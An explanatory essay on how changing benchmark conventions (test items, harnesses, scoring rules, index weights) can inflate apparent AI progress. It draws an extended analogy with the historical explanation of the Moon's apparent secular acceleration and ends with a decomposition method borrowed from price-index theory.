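# Apparent trends from a drifting reference standard: separating real AI progress from changes in how benchmarks measure it

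## What a benchmark score is measured against

A trend in a series of measurements can come from the thing measured, the standard it is measured against, or both. For example, a trainer might use an old clock to measure how many metres a runner covers per minute. The runner always covers 5 metres per second, so while the clock is accurate, the trainer records 300 metres per minute. Then the clock begins to run slow, and each of its "minutes" lasts one second longer every week. After ten weeks, a clock minute lasts 70 seconds and the runner covers 350 metres in it. The trainer's records show a steady improvement of 5 metres per minute each week, even though the runner's speed has not changed.

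The clock is the *reference standard*, the thing a quantity is measured against. The rise in the notebook is an *apparent trend*, the recorded change over time, whatever its cause. Now suppose the runner did train, and reached 5.2 metres per second by the tenth week. The notebook would show 364 metres per minute, a rise of 64. An accurate clock would have given a rise from 300 to 312. Those 12 metres per minute are the *real gain*, but the trainer can't separate them from the other 52 using the notebook alone. To do that, the trainer has to time something else, such as a wheel that turns at a constant rate. If the wheel seems to speed up too, the clock has slowed. Astronomers had the same problem when they timed the Moon's motion by the Earth's rotation, which was slowing.

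Tests of artificial intelligence raise the same problem. An AI benchmark is a set of questions or tasks, with a rule for marking the results, that developers and outside testers use to compare models. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that industry leaders and policy analysts cite the resulting curves as evidence of rapid growth in capability. The reference standard behind such a curve includes the test, the scoring rules, the setup in which the model runs and the scale of the reported number. Any single choice within it, such as the answer key or the time limit, is a *convention*. Real gain is the difference between two models when a tester measures both under the same conventions. How far that difference reflects ability beyond the test is a separate question.

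### How testers make a score

*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) reduces an evaluation to selecting the items, scoring the model on each, and combining the item scores into one number. In practice, the reported score also depends on the software that runs the model and on how the average is converted into the unit the public sees.

A benchmark score depends first on the list of tasks. GPQA Diamond, a widely used science test, has 198 multiple-choice questions. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming problems, each from a real issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects. Between two test dates, the maintainers may add, remove or rewrite items, and testers may run only part of the list but report the result under the same name. The research group Epoch AI runs the 484 SWE-bench Verified problems it has validated on its own machines, according to its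 *SWE-bench Verified*. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that OpenAI ran 477 of the problems for two of its models because of infrastructure trouble.

A model takes a test through a *harness*, or scaffold, which is the software around the model, including its prompts, tools, retry rules and limits on time or tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Any of these can change between test dates. Even for GPQA Diamond, which needs little more than a question and an instruction, Epoch AI found that four software packages used three different default settings for the randomness of answers. One model's average score ranged from 74% to 80% with different prompts and settings, though the test has so few questions that chance alone could produce this spread. Changing the harness can matter much more on coding tasks, where the model works with tools over many steps. The test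 machine can also affect the result. Anthropic notes that under a strict memory limit, a brief spike in memory use can end a run that would otherwise have succeeded.

Then a rule turns each answer into a mark. For a multiple-choice question, a short program looks for the letter of the chosen option. For a SWE-bench problem, the tester runs two sets of software tests that the model never sees. One set fails on the original code and passes once the fault is fixed. The other checks that the rest of the program still works. The model passes only if its code passes every test. For open-ended answers, testers often use a second language model as judge. By the next test date, testers may have corrected the key, loosened the tests or changed the judge. Small details of the rule can also change a mark. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a grader that marked "96.12" as wrong because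 the key had 96.124991.

Averaging the marks involves choices too. Models give different answers on different runs, so testers repeat each task. If a model succeeds on 75% of its attempts, a tester can report 75%, the 98% chance of at least one success in three independent attempts, or the 42% chance of succeeding in all three. Anthropic says the choice depends on the purpose, since one success may be enough for a coding tool, while a customer-service agent has to be consistent. Testers must also decide whether to count crashed runs as failures or repeat them.

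A score also depends on its unit. A percentage can be reported without further calculation. Index points combine several tests. The current Intelligence Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026), for example, gives nine tests weights of between 5% and 15% each, so changing the weights changes every model's total. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports minutes or hours of human work. It mostly hires skilled people to do the tasks and averages their successful times, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve of the model's success rate against the human time. The *time horizon* is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. The fitting method is also a convention, and it affects the result. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that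 correcting one mistake in the fitting cut the figures for recent models by up to 20%, and those for earlier models by less.

### An invented example

Suppose a tester gives model A a ten-question test in January. Six answers match the key. The seventh is 3.14 where the key has 3.1416, and the marking program counts it as wrong. On the eighth question, the harness stops the run at the time limit, and the last two answers are plainly wrong. A's score is 60%. The tester publishes an index that is the plain average of this test and another one, on which A scores 50%, so the reported number is 55 points.

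By June the tester accepts rounded answers and has doubled the time limit. A newer model, B, gets 9 out of 10 on the first test and the same 50% on the other, which gives it 70 points on the index. The published curve has risen 15 points in five months. The tester then runs A again under the June rules. The rounded answer counts, the slow run finishes correctly, and A scores 80% on the first test and 65 points on the index. The real gain from A to B is therefore 5 points, and the other 10 came from the changed rules.

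Model A serves the same purpose as the constant wheel. It is a *frozen model*: its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, no longer change, so any shift in its score beyond sampling noise comes from the conventions. Real cases are similar to this invented one. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a reported score of 65% on GPQA Diamond, but Epoch AI got an average of 55% over 16 runs and attributed the gap to differences in settings.

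Outside testers usually reach a model through a company that hosts it. When Epoch AI ran the same open models through several hosts, every model's score varied by host. Some hosts returned incomplete answers or had a lower limit on answer length than they advertised. A tester who reruns an unchanged model through a new host has therefore changed the test setup, perhaps without knowing it.

### Why the conventions keep changing

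Most of this trouble would go away if testers could leave the reference standard alone, but a fixed test seldom stays useful for long, mainly because of *saturation*. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest level the test seems to allow. It calls the pattern stagnation when the scores cluster well below that level, since a better kind of model may still pull ahead.

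Akhtar and colleagues measured the bunching of top scores by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the expected noise, then converting the result to an index from 0 to 1. Of 60 language benchmarks, 29 had an index of 0.7 or above, which counts as high or very high saturation. That number depends on how the noise is calculated. To keep very large tests from dominating, they used the square root of the number of questions, so a test of 400 questions was treated as if it had 20. If the best score on such a test is 90% and the fifth-best is 86%, the index is about 0.86. With all 400 questions counted, it is 0.05. When they checked this choice, fewer than one in five benchmarks stayed in the same saturation class, but the ranking changed little, so it seems safer to rely on the ranking than on the figure of 29. The index also measures only bunching, so it can be high even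 when the scores are low.

Benchmarks also change because of errors. These often come to light as models near the maximum score, because faulty items make up a growing share of what models still fail. This happened to coding benchmarks twice in 2026. OpenAI had published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 as a cleaned-up version of an older test. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) explains that the company stopped reporting the scores because many of the problems that models kept failing had faulty tests, and because the models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

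The successor did not last either, as OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on 8 July, less than five months after making it (the date is from The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*). OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the pass rate of leading models on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and estimates that about 30% of the tasks were broken. If every broken task were impossible to pass, no model could have passed much more than 70% of the tasks. So models must have passed some of the broken ones, and OpenAI did find tests that let incomplete fixes through.

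Epoch AI's podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* estimates that most benchmarks now stay useful for only months, and very good ones for a year or two. METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, and its *February 2026 progress report* already described the suite as "nearly saturated".

Testers also update their harnesses to see what a model can do with current tools. Epoch AI substantially upgraded its SWE-bench Verified harness in February 2026, so its scores from before and after that month may differ even for the same model.

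Several conventions often change on the same day. On 27 October 2026, Artificial Analysis released version 5 of its index, which added two tests, revised three and removed three. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had debuted the week before, went from 3 points behind the leader under the old version to 12 points behind under the new one. *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated* (Pearl, 2026) reported that it fell from fourth place to ninth. The model had not become worse, but the 12 points may still describe it better than the 3 did, because more of the new index uses questions or answers that developers cannot look up. Pearl also cites the physicist Stephen Hsu, who thinks that Chinese laboratories have given little priority to mathematics and science. If he is right, the revision exposed a weakness the model already had.

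### Ability and difficulty

A percentage score depends on how able the model is and on how hard the questions are. An *item response model*, a tool from educational testing, treats the two separately. It gives each test-taker an ability and each question a difficulty, and predicts success from the gap between them. In its simplest form, with one parameter for each question:

logit p = ability − difficulty

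Here p is the probability of a correct answer, and logit p is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). A model of ability 2 has a 50% chance of answering a question of difficulty 2 correctly. On a question of difficulty 1, the gap between ability and difficulty is 1 and p is 73%. On a very easy question, of difficulty −2, the gap is 4 and p is 98%. Hofmann and colleagues use a fuller version that multiplies the gap by a number for how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. When that number is 1, their formula reduces to this one.

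If the model's ability rises by 0.1, its chance of success goes up by 2.5 percentage points on the question of difficulty 2, but by less than 0.2 points on the very easy question. Scores on a test made up mostly of easy questions will therefore stay almost flat while ability keeps growing, which is why saturated tests lose their use. A fixed test can hide progress this way, just as a changed test can show progress that did not happen.

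A benchmark score can rise because a model's ability increased or because the questions became easier. When ability and difficulty are both 2, the success rate is 50%. It rises to 73% if either ability increases to 3 or difficulty falls to 1 while the other stays at 2. Someone who has only the two percentages cannot tell which change occurred.

After Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest problems in METR's suite, the newsletter Understanding AI wrote that nobody could yet tell whether the apparent acceleration of recent months was "real or just a statistical artifact". The same doubt applies to any benchmark curve whose conventions have changed over time, because some of the rise may come from changes in the scoring, test content, setup or scale rather than from real gains.

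## How the Moon's apparent acceleration was explained

Astronomers spent more than two centuries on a similar problem with the Moon. When they compared old eclipse records with their own observations, the Moon seemed to have sped up. Part of this acceleration was real, because the planets were slowly changing the Earth's orbit. But astronomers also kept time by the Earth's rotation, which was slowing down, so the Moon appeared to speed up more than it did. The tides that slowed the Earth's rotation also slowed the Moon, which cancelled most of the effect of the timekeeping error and made the error much harder to find.

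The Moon's *longitude* is its angle along the ecliptic, the Sun's apparent yearly path through the stars. Its *mean motion* is the average rate at which this angle grows, after monthly and yearly irregularities cancel out. A *secular acceleration* is a slow, long-lasting, non-periodic change in the mean motion. Astronomers measure small angles in arcminutes (′), 60 to a degree, and arcseconds (″), 60 to an arcminute.

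If the Moon's mean motion changes steadily, the Moon drifts from its predicted place in proportion to the square of the time. Astronomers therefore write the drift as a number of arcseconds multiplied by T², with T in centuries. A drift of 10″ T² is 10″ after one century and 4,000″ after twenty, which is more than twice the width of the full Moon. The Moon takes about two hours to cover that distance, so the drift can shift the time of an ancient eclipse by that much.

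### Halley's suspicion and Dunthorne's figure

Edmond Halley told the Royal Society in London on 19 October 1692 that he thought the heavenly motions had changed. *Dunthorne, Mayer, and Lalande on the Secular Acceleration of the Moon* (Steele, 2010) quotes the society's record of the meeting. Halley complained that astronomers had instead reconciled old and new observations by changing the longitudes of cities. Ptolemy and his successors had put Babylon almost half an hour (about 7 degrees of longitude) too far west. Halley attributed the change in the heavenly motions to resistance from the aether, a thin medium supposed to fill space, and concluded that the world could not be eternal.

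Ancient observers recorded eclipses in local time, so to compare a record with tables made in Europe, an astronomer has to know the observer's longitude. An error of one degree shifts the time by four minutes, in which the Moon moves about 2′. In *Some Account of the Ancient State of the City of Palmyra* (1695), Halley asked travellers to time lunar eclipses at Baghdad, Aleppo and Alexandria. With the longitudes of those cities, he wrote, he could state "in what Proportion the Moon's Motion does Accelerate". He promised a demonstration but gave no figure for the acceleration.

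In *A Letter from the Rev. Mr. Richard Dunthorne* (1749), Richard Dunthorne of Cambridge describes searching old records for eclipses that could show whether the Moon was accelerating. Tycho Brahe's sixteenth-century observations agreed with Dunthorne's tables but were too recent to help much. Fifteenth-century observations from Nuremberg suggested an acceleration but disagreed among themselves. Two solar eclipses observed near Cairo in 977 and 978 were more useful, because a French expedition had since measured the longitude there. In both cases the tables put the Moon about 8′ ahead of its observed place.

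For much older eclipses, the error was in the opposite direction. Observers at Babylon in the fourth century BC saw the Moon set while it was partly eclipsed. Dunthorne's tables put the start of that eclipse more than an hour after moonset, so the Moon must have been 40′ or 50′ ahead of its position in the tables. An eclipse at Alexandria in 201 BC began about 40 minutes earlier than the tables predicted, which put the Moon almost 20′ ahead. The oldest record, from 721 BC, implied that the Moon was at most a little more than 50′ ahead.

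Dunthorne assumed a steady acceleration and found that "10″ in 100 Years" fitted best. Under that assumption, his tables were correct for the years 700 and 1700 and wrong at other dates. The errors he printed match the formula 10″ × (T − 7)(T − 17), where T is the date in centuries AD. For 700 BC, this gives 10″ × 14 × 24, or 56′, as in his list. His figure is therefore the coefficient of T². He based it on a handful of loosely described eclipses and admitted that he could not tell from them whether the acceleration had been uniform. Even so, later estimates ranged only from about 10″ to nearly 13″.

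### Laplace's explanation and Adams's correction

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace published an explanation in 1787. The pull of the other planets is currently making the Earth's orbit round the Sun slowly more circular, so its *eccentricity* (its departure from a circle) is falling. Laplace showed that this change speeds up the Moon.

A clear summary of the reasoning comes from the man who later corrected it, the English mathematician John Couch Adams. Adams, in *On the Secular Variation of the Moon's Mean Motion* (1853), begins with the Sun's disturbing force, which on average weakens the Earth's hold on the Moon. This force depends on the inverse cube of the Sun's distance. For an orbit with mean distance a and eccentricity e, the average of that quantity over a year is

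1 / [a³(1 − e²)^(3/2)] ≈ (1 + 3e²/2) / a³

As e falls, the average disturbance therefore weakens and the Earth's hold on the Moon strengthens, even though the Earth's mean distance from the Sun stays the same. Laplace also assumed that the line from the Earth to the Moon still sweeps out the same area in a given time. It follows that if the Earth's hold strengthens by one part in a million, the Moon's distance shrinks by one part in a million and its angular speed rises by two parts in a million.

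The largest term in the result is (3/2)m² × 1,270″ T². Here m is the Sun's mean motion divided by the Moon's, about 0.0748, and the 1,270″ comes from the rate at which e² is falling. This comes to about +10.7″ T², close to Dunthorne's figure. *The Hill–Brown Theory of the Moon's Motion* (Wilson, 2010), a history of lunar theory, confirms that Laplace's value agreed well with observation. Damoiseau and Plana later carried the calculation much further and changed the number only slightly.

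Adams found that all three had made the same mistake. He noticed it while filling a gap in a textbook by the French astronomer Pontécoulant, who had copied Plana's result without checking it. When Adams did the calculation himself, his second term differed from Plana's in both size and sign.

The assumption about the swept area was wrong. Part of the Sun's disturbing force acts along the Moon's path and changes the rate at which the Moon sweeps out area. In the older theory, the changes between half moon and new moon exactly cancel those between new moon and the next half moon, because the orbit is symmetrical about the line to the Sun. But the eccentricity of the Earth's orbit is falling, so the disturbing force differs slightly at matching points before and after new moon. This makes the Moon's orbit slightly lopsided, and the changes no longer cancel. The difference is tiny each month,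 but it accumulates over centuries and reduces the acceleration.

With Adams's second term, the formula becomes

(3m²/2 − 3771m⁴/64) × 1,270″ T²

which is 10.7″ − 2.3″, or about 8.3″ T². Plana's second term had taken off only 0.7″, so the correction was 1.66″. Adams thought that this "probably will not differ widely from the complete correction", though he said that the calculation had to go further. In fact, further terms brought the total down to about 6″, so the complete correction was much larger than he expected. Van Flandern (1970), in *The Secular Acceleration of the Moon*, gives +6.03″ T² from a calculation that the lunar theorist Ernest Brown published in 1915. Wilson, like many historians, credits the 1853 paper with cutting Laplace's value to about half the observed acceleration, but the paper contains only the first step.

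A sharp controversy lasted several years, because Adams was asking astronomers to give up a theory that matched the observations for one that did not. The eclipses could not settle whether Laplace's algebra was complete, so an independent calculation was needed. Charles Delaunay, who spent about twenty years on his own algebraic theory of the Moon, provided one, and it agreed with Adams's. Other astronomers eventually accepted the result, which meant that Laplace's close match had been a coincidence and that 4″ or 5″ of the observed T² term was unexplained.

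### Why the tides count twice

In the 1860s Delaunay and William Ferrel independently suggested that part of the Moon's acceleration was only apparent. If the tides slow the Earth's rotation, each day lasts slightly longer than the last, and the Moon seems to speed up, as a runner would if timed by a slowing clock.

The Moon's gravity raises bulges in the oceans on the near and far sides of the Earth. The Earth turns once a day, while the Moon takes about a month to orbit it, so the Earth's rotation carries the bulges ahead of the Moon. The Moon pulls back on the nearer bulge more strongly than it pulls on the farther one, which slows the Earth's rotation.

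The bulge also pulls the Moon forward, which raises it into a higher orbit, where it goes round more slowly. The Moon gains the angular momentum that the Earth loses, even though the Moon's angular speed falls. The tides therefore have two opposite effects on the observed trend. They lengthen the day, which makes the Moon appear to accelerate, and they also slow the Moon itself. The French astronomer Emmanuel Liais was the first to suggest this combination.

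Modern measurements of the Moon's distance show how large the real slowing is. Espenak and Meeus, in *Secular Acceleration of the Moon*, report that the Moon is receding by 3.8 centimetres a year, which is about one part in ten billion of its distance of about 384,000 kilometres. By Kepler's third law, the square of the angular speed times the cube of the distance stays constant, so a small fractional rise in distance lowers the angular speed by one and a half times that fraction. The Moon covers 17.3 million arcseconds a year, so its angular speed falls by about 0.0026″ per year every year, or about 26″ per century squared. Espenak and Meeus use −25.858″ per century squared in their eclipse calculations.

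Someone who missed the Moon's real slowing would greatly underestimate the clock error. The Moon moves about 0.55″ in a second of time, so if the Earth's slowing rotation alone accounted for the missing 4.5″ T², the clock error would be about 8 seconds times T². The actual error is about 32 seconds times T², four times as large.

### Adding up the three parts

The numbers are easy to confuse because authors use "secular acceleration" for two different quantities. If the Moon's angular speed changes at a constant rate A, its longitude drifts by ½AT² over time T, so the coefficient of T² is half the rate. Morrison's *The Secular Accelerations of the Moon's Orbital Motion and the Earth's Rotation* (1972) uses the term for the rate and notes that earlier authors used it for the coefficient. Dunthorne's 10″ and Brown's 6.03″ are coefficients, while the laser-ranging value of −25.858″ is a rate.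 Adding them without converting would count the Moon's slowing twice.

The planetary part is +6.0″ T², from Brown. The tidal slowing of the Moon is half of −25.858″, or −12.9″ T².

The clock's part follows from the length of the day, which has grown by an average of about 1.7 milliseconds per century over the past 27 centuries. So in the first century after any starting date, the average day is about 0.85 milliseconds longer than the day at the start. Over 36,525 days, the excess adds up to 31 seconds. Published formulas for the clock error use 31 or 32 seconds times T², depending on rounding. The Moon moves 0.549″ per second, so this error produces an apparent acceleration of 17.0″ to 17.6″ times T².

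| Part | Real or apparent | Coefficient of T² |
|---|---|---|
| Falling eccentricity of the Earth's orbit | real | +6.0″ |
| Tidal slowing of the Moon | real | −12.9″ |
| Lengthening day | apparent | about +17.5″ |
| Total | | about +10.6″ |

The total is close to Dunthorne's 10″. It is also close to the 11.3″ or so that the Dutch astronomer Willem de Sitter obtained in 1927 from ancient eclipses and other records, including 5.22″ beyond the planetary part. Longitudes measured from the equinox need a further adjustment, which Van Flandern puts at 1.11″ T², because the equinox itself moves at a changing rate. This extra term reflects only the choice of starting point for the angle.

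The real motion of the Moon has a coefficient of 6.0″ − 12.9″, or −6.9″. The Moon is therefore slowing down when measured against a uniform clock, and the observed acceleration was wrong in both sign and size.

The close total does not prove that the two tidal parts are right, because astronomers do not derive them independently. To calculate the Earth's clock error from old eclipses, they first assume a value for the Moon's slowing, usually −26″ per century squared. Espenak and Meeus adopt a slightly different value and adjust the published clock errors to match, by 0.91 seconds times T² (with T in centuries) for every arcsecond of change in the assumed rate. The Moon moves 0.5″ in 0.91 seconds, which is also how far a one-arcsecond change in the rate shifts its calculated position after one century. A mistake in one part would therefore produce an opposite mistake in the other and leave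 the total unchanged. Laser measurements are needed to separate the two parts, because the eclipse timings determine only their total.

The clock's part also has more than one physical cause. Espenak and Meeus calculate from the Moon's recession that the day should lengthen by about 2.3 milliseconds per century, more than the 1.7 in the historical record. The difference seems to arise mainly because land near the poles is still rising after the last ice age, which moves mass closer to the Earth's axis and speeds up its rotation. Tidal braking alone would contribute about +23″ T² to the Moon's apparent motion, and the opposing effects reduce this by about 6″ T².

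### Spencer Jones's test

In the 1860s, the slowing of Earth's rotation was only a plausible explanation for the part of the Moon's acceleration that gravity could not account for. The American astronomer Simon Newcomb soon found that the Moon also ran ahead of or fell behind its predicted position irregularly, sometimes for decades. Changes in Earth's rotation, which served as the clock, could explain both, but so could some unknown influence on the Moon. Astronomers had to time other bodies with the same clock to tell which explanation was right.

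If the clock is wrong by 30 seconds, every body timed by it will seem 30 seconds ahead or behind. The error in each body's angular position will be proportional to its mean motion. The Moon moves across the sky 13.37 times as fast as the Sun. Mercury orbits the Sun 4.15 times as fast as the Earth, and Venus 1.63 times as fast. A 30-second error should therefore appear as about 1.2″ for the Sun, 2.0″ for Venus, 5.1″ for Mercury and 16.5″ for the Moon.

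Harold Spencer Jones, Britain's Astronomer Royal, tested this in *The Rotation of the Earth* (1939). He used the Sun's position from 1750 onwards, Mercury's passages across the Sun since 1677, and observations of Venus since the 1830s. He analysed the steady acceleration and the irregular fluctuations separately.

Spencer Jones modelled the fluctuations by taking the pattern seen in the Moon, scaling it by each body's mean motion, and multiplying it by an adjustable factor Q. If the clock is the cause, Q must be 1. His own earlier study had found 1.19 and De Sitter had found 1.25, and nobody had a convincing explanation for a value above 1.

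Spencer Jones suspected errors in the solar observations. Earlier work had relied on the Sun's right ascension, its east-west position, which observers found by timing the Sun as it crossed a line in the telescope. The results depended on each observer's habits and shifted when observatories changed their methods, first from listening to clock beats to tapping a key, and later to a moving-wire device. The Sun's declination, its north-south position, was less affected by these errors. Spencer Jones found Q = 1.025 using only declinations for the Sun, and 1.062 when he added the right ascensions. The probable error, a range with an even chance of containing the true value, was about 0.033, so neither result gave good reason to reject Q = 1.

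Observations of the Sun alone gave a steady acceleration of 1.14″ T², with a probable error of 0.11″. Observations of Mercury, divided by 4.15 to put them on the Sun's scale, gave 1.24″ T², with a probable error of 0.04″. The two agreed, as they should if the same clock error caused both. The Venus observations covered too short a time to add to this estimate. The combined value for the Sun was 1.23″ T², equivalent to a clock error of 30 seconds times T², which is close to the modern value of 31 or 32 seconds.

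Spencer Jones's result also made it possible to separate the Moon's own slowing from the clock error. Murray (1957), in *The Secular Acceleration of the Moon, and the Lunar Tidal Couple*, writes the differences between observation and gravitational theory in this form:

Moon: a + bT + (q + s)T² + B

Sun: a′ + b′T + (sT² + B) / 13.37

Here q is the Moon's real tidal acceleration, s is the apparent acceleration from the slowing Earth, and B is the effect of irregular changes in the Earth's rotation. The a and b terms correct the starting positions and average speeds. Multiplying the Sun's equation by 13.37 and subtracting it from the Moon's removes both s and B, leaving only qT² and the corrections to starting position and speed.

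Spencer Jones had taken de Sitter's 5.22″ for q + s, the Moon's apparent acceleration. Multiplying the Sun's 1.23″ by 13.37 gives 16.44″ for s, the part caused by the clock. The real acceleration q is therefore −11.22″ T². If the clock had been the only cause, the Moon would have shown an apparent acceleration of 16.44″.

The value of q does not depend on the choice of 5.22″. If the Moon's total were one arcsecond higher, the analysis would raise the Sun's value by 0.0747″, and 13.37 times that is again one arcsecond. The method cannot separate a steady slowing of the Earth's rotation from slow irregular changes, since the two can look alike over two or three centuries. Wilson nevertheless treats the 1939 paper as the conclusive proof that the Earth's rotation varies.

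### Ephemeris Time and atomic clocks

Once astronomers accepted that the Earth rotates unevenly, they needed another clock. In 1948 the astronomer Gerald Clemence proposed using the motions of the Solar System, and the International Astronomical Union adopted the resulting scale, Ephemeris Time, in 1952. An *ephemeris* is a table of predicted positions. To find the Ephemeris Time of an observation, astronomers measured a body's position and looked up the time listed for that position in the ephemeris. The scale was formally based on the Sun's motion, but astronomers usually used the Moon because it moves 13 times as fast against the stars and so gives a more precise time.

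That choice meant astronomers could not use the time they read from the Moon to check the Moon's own motion. The lunar ephemeris already included Spencer Jones's −11.22″ T². If the true coefficient is −12.9″, the Moon falls behind its predicted place by 1.7″ T², astronomers read an earlier time from the table, and Ephemeris Time runs behind by 3.1 seconds times T². But the Moon's observed position still matches the ephemeris exactly at that time. A benchmark that set the difficulty of its questions from the scores of the models under test could hide their progress in the same way. The Sun could in principle expose the lunar error, but it moves only 0.13″ in 3.1 seconds.

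Murray warned in 1957 that Ephemeris Time would no longer be uniform if the Moon's tidal acceleration changed. His analysis of ancient observations gave a coefficient of about −21″ for the tidal slowing, almost twice Spencer Jones's modern value. He thought the tides might have changed, since much of the friction seemed to occur in a few shallow seas, where changes in coastline or sea level would matter.

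Atomic clocks avoided this circularity because their rate did not depend on the Moon or the Earth. The first caesium clock began operating in 1955. Astronomers used three years of lunar observations to match one second of Ephemeris Time to 9,192,631,770 cycles of the caesium signal, and the official definition of the second still uses that number. Using the Moon for this calibration did not bring back the circularity, because a second that is always too long or too short by the same amount adds an error proportional to T and cannot produce a false T² term.

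Van Flandern, at the US Naval Observatory, made an early attempt to measure the Moon's acceleration against atomic time. He used about 7,000 occultations, in which the Moon hides a star, from 1950 to 1969. He had atomic time for those since 1955. He found a coefficient of −15″ beyond the −11.22″ already in the ephemeris, or about −26″ in total, with a formal error of 2″. After allowing for systematic errors, he put the likely range at −18″ to −34″.

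The measurement was extremely difficult because about 14 years of atomic time is very short for detecting a T² effect. T² never exceeded 0.005 when counted from the middle of the period, so the extra −15″ amounted to a displacement of less than 0.08″. Van Flandern noted that slow errors in the lunar theory could look like an acceleration over so few years. Atomic time might also have drifted against Ephemeris Time. He expected a few more years of data to show whether the result was real.

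A more precise method had been available since 1969, when astronomers began timing laser pulses to reflectors that the Apollo missions left on the Moon. They can now measure the Moon's distance to within a few centimetres. Wilson estimates that the new distance measurements improved accuracy by about four orders of magnitude. Van Flandern's result is about twice the laser value, although the published figures, −26″ and −25.858″, look nearly the same, because his figure is a coefficient and the laser value is a rate.

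| Source of the tidal value | Coefficient of T² | Rate per century squared |
|---|---|---|
| Spencer Jones, Sun, Moon and Mercury | −11.2″ | −22.4″ |
| Murray, ancient observations | −21″ | −42″ |
| Van Flandern, occultations and atomic time | −26″ | −52″ |
| Laser ranging, as used by Espenak and Meeus | −12.9″ | −25.9″ |

The laser value lies outside even Van Flandern's wider range. Spencer Jones's result came closest, though it differed from the laser value by about three times its stated probable error. Morrison had argued that the uncertainty should be at least doubled. Later studies of ancient eclipses are consistent with the laser value, so the large change in the tides that Murray suspected probably came from an error in the early analyses. Espenak and Meeus still caution that the Moon's acceleration may not be constant.

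Morrison also showed how a wrong tidal value could produce results that agreed convincingly with each other. In 1966 the physicist Robert Dicke had combined Spencer Jones's tidal value of −11.22″ with five ancient solar eclipses. Where a total eclipse was seen depends on both the Moon's position and the Earth's rotation, so once the Moon's slowing is known, each eclipse gives a value for the clock error. Dicke's values, written as an apparent acceleration of the Sun, clustered around 1.17″ T² with a standard error of only 0.02″. He took this consistency as a sign that they were reliable, and then considered whether the strength of gravity had changed over two thousand years.

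Morrison repeated the calculation with −15.0″ in place of −11.22″. The eclipses then gave 1.47″, again with a standard error of 0.02″. The results were consistent with each other under either value, so their consistency could not show which value was right. The result varies linearly with the assumed value, and interpolating to the laser value of −12.9″ gives about 1.30″ T² for the Sun. That corresponds to a clock error of about 32 T² seconds, close to the modern figure.

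## Splitting an apparent trend into real gain and changed conventions

The Moon's apparent acceleration was a sum of parts, and a recorded change in benchmark scores can be broken up in much the same way. Write S(m, v) for the score of model m under conventions v. A tester measures an old model A under the old conventions v1, and later a new model B under the new conventions v2. The recorded change is S(B, v2) − S(A, v1). Adding and subtracting S(A, v2) gives

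S(B, v2) − S(A, v1) = [S(B, v2) − S(A, v2)] + [S(A, v2) − S(A, v1)]

Here S(B, v2) − S(A, v2) is the real gain, because both models are scored under the same conventions. The rest, S(A, v2) − S(A, v1), is the change in one frozen model's score, so it comes from the conventions.

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) uses a longer version of S, in which a score depends on the model, the benchmark version, the prompting or agent protocol, the computing budget, the judge and random noise. The letter v stands for all of these except the model and the noise.

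The tester could equally well have added and subtracted S(B, v1), the new model's score under the old conventions:

S(B, v2) − S(A, v1) = [S(B, v1) − S(A, v1)] + [S(B, v2) − S(B, v1)]

The two versions agree if the new conventions add the same number of points to both models. Often they don't. Suppose the old conventions allow ten minutes for each task and the new ones allow an hour. Model A usually gets stuck early, so the extra time helps it only a little, while B can keep working productively. The invented scores are:

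| | Ten-minute limit (v1) | One-hour limit (v2) |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 50% |
| Model B | 50% | 80% |

The published score rises from 40% to 80%. With the ten-minute limit, B beats A by 10 points, so the changed limit accounts for the other 30. With the one-hour limit, B beats A by 30 points, so the changed limit accounts for only 10. Both calculations are correct, and each gives the real gain under its own conventions. The two gains differ by 20 points because the extra time raises B's score by 20 points more than A's, which statisticians call an *interaction*.

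Mixing the two calculations is also a mistake. Adding B's lead under the old limit (10 points) to A's improvement under the new one (10 points) accounts for only 20 of the 40 points.

Some interactions come from the percentage scale alone. For example, if every question on a test has difficulty 0 in the one-parameter item response model, two AI models with abilities 0 and 2 score 50% and 88%. If new conventions lower every difficulty by 1, the scores become 73% and 95%. The lead shrinks from 38 points to 22, although the gap in ability is still 2. Converting the percentages to logits removes this interaction but not the one in the time-limit example, where B's lead is 0.41 logits under the short limit and 1.39 under the long one.

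Interactions are hard to detect because estimating one combines the noise from all four scores. If each score has an independent standard error of 3 points, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 4 points, and the interaction has a standard error of 6.

### Old baskets and new baskets

Economists have dealt with this ambiguity since the nineteenth century. A household may spend more because prices rose or because it bought more. Diewert (2021), in *Consumer Price Index Theory*, describes the task as splitting the ratio of spending in two periods into a price index multiplied by a quantity index. The Laspeyres price index compares the cost of the old basket of goods at old and new prices. The Paasche price index does the same for the new basket.

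Whether a household appears to be buying more or less can depend on which basket of goods is used to measure prices. Suppose a household buys 10 loaves and 10 fish at €1 each, for €20. Later the price of fish rises to €3 while bread stays at €1, and the household buys 20 loaves and 5 fish for €35, which is 1.75 times what it spent before. The old basket would now cost €40, so by the Laspeyres index prices have doubled and the household is buying 12.5% less. The new basket would have cost €25 at the old prices, so by the Paasche index prices have risen by 40% and the household is buying 25% more.

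Diewert calls the two indices "equally plausible" and recommends their geometric mean, the Fisher index. By that index, prices in this example rise 67% and quantities rise about 5%. Benchmark changes add rather than multiply, so the equivalent for benchmarks is the arithmetic mean of the two splits. In the time-limit example, that gives 20 points of real gain and 20 points from the changed limit.

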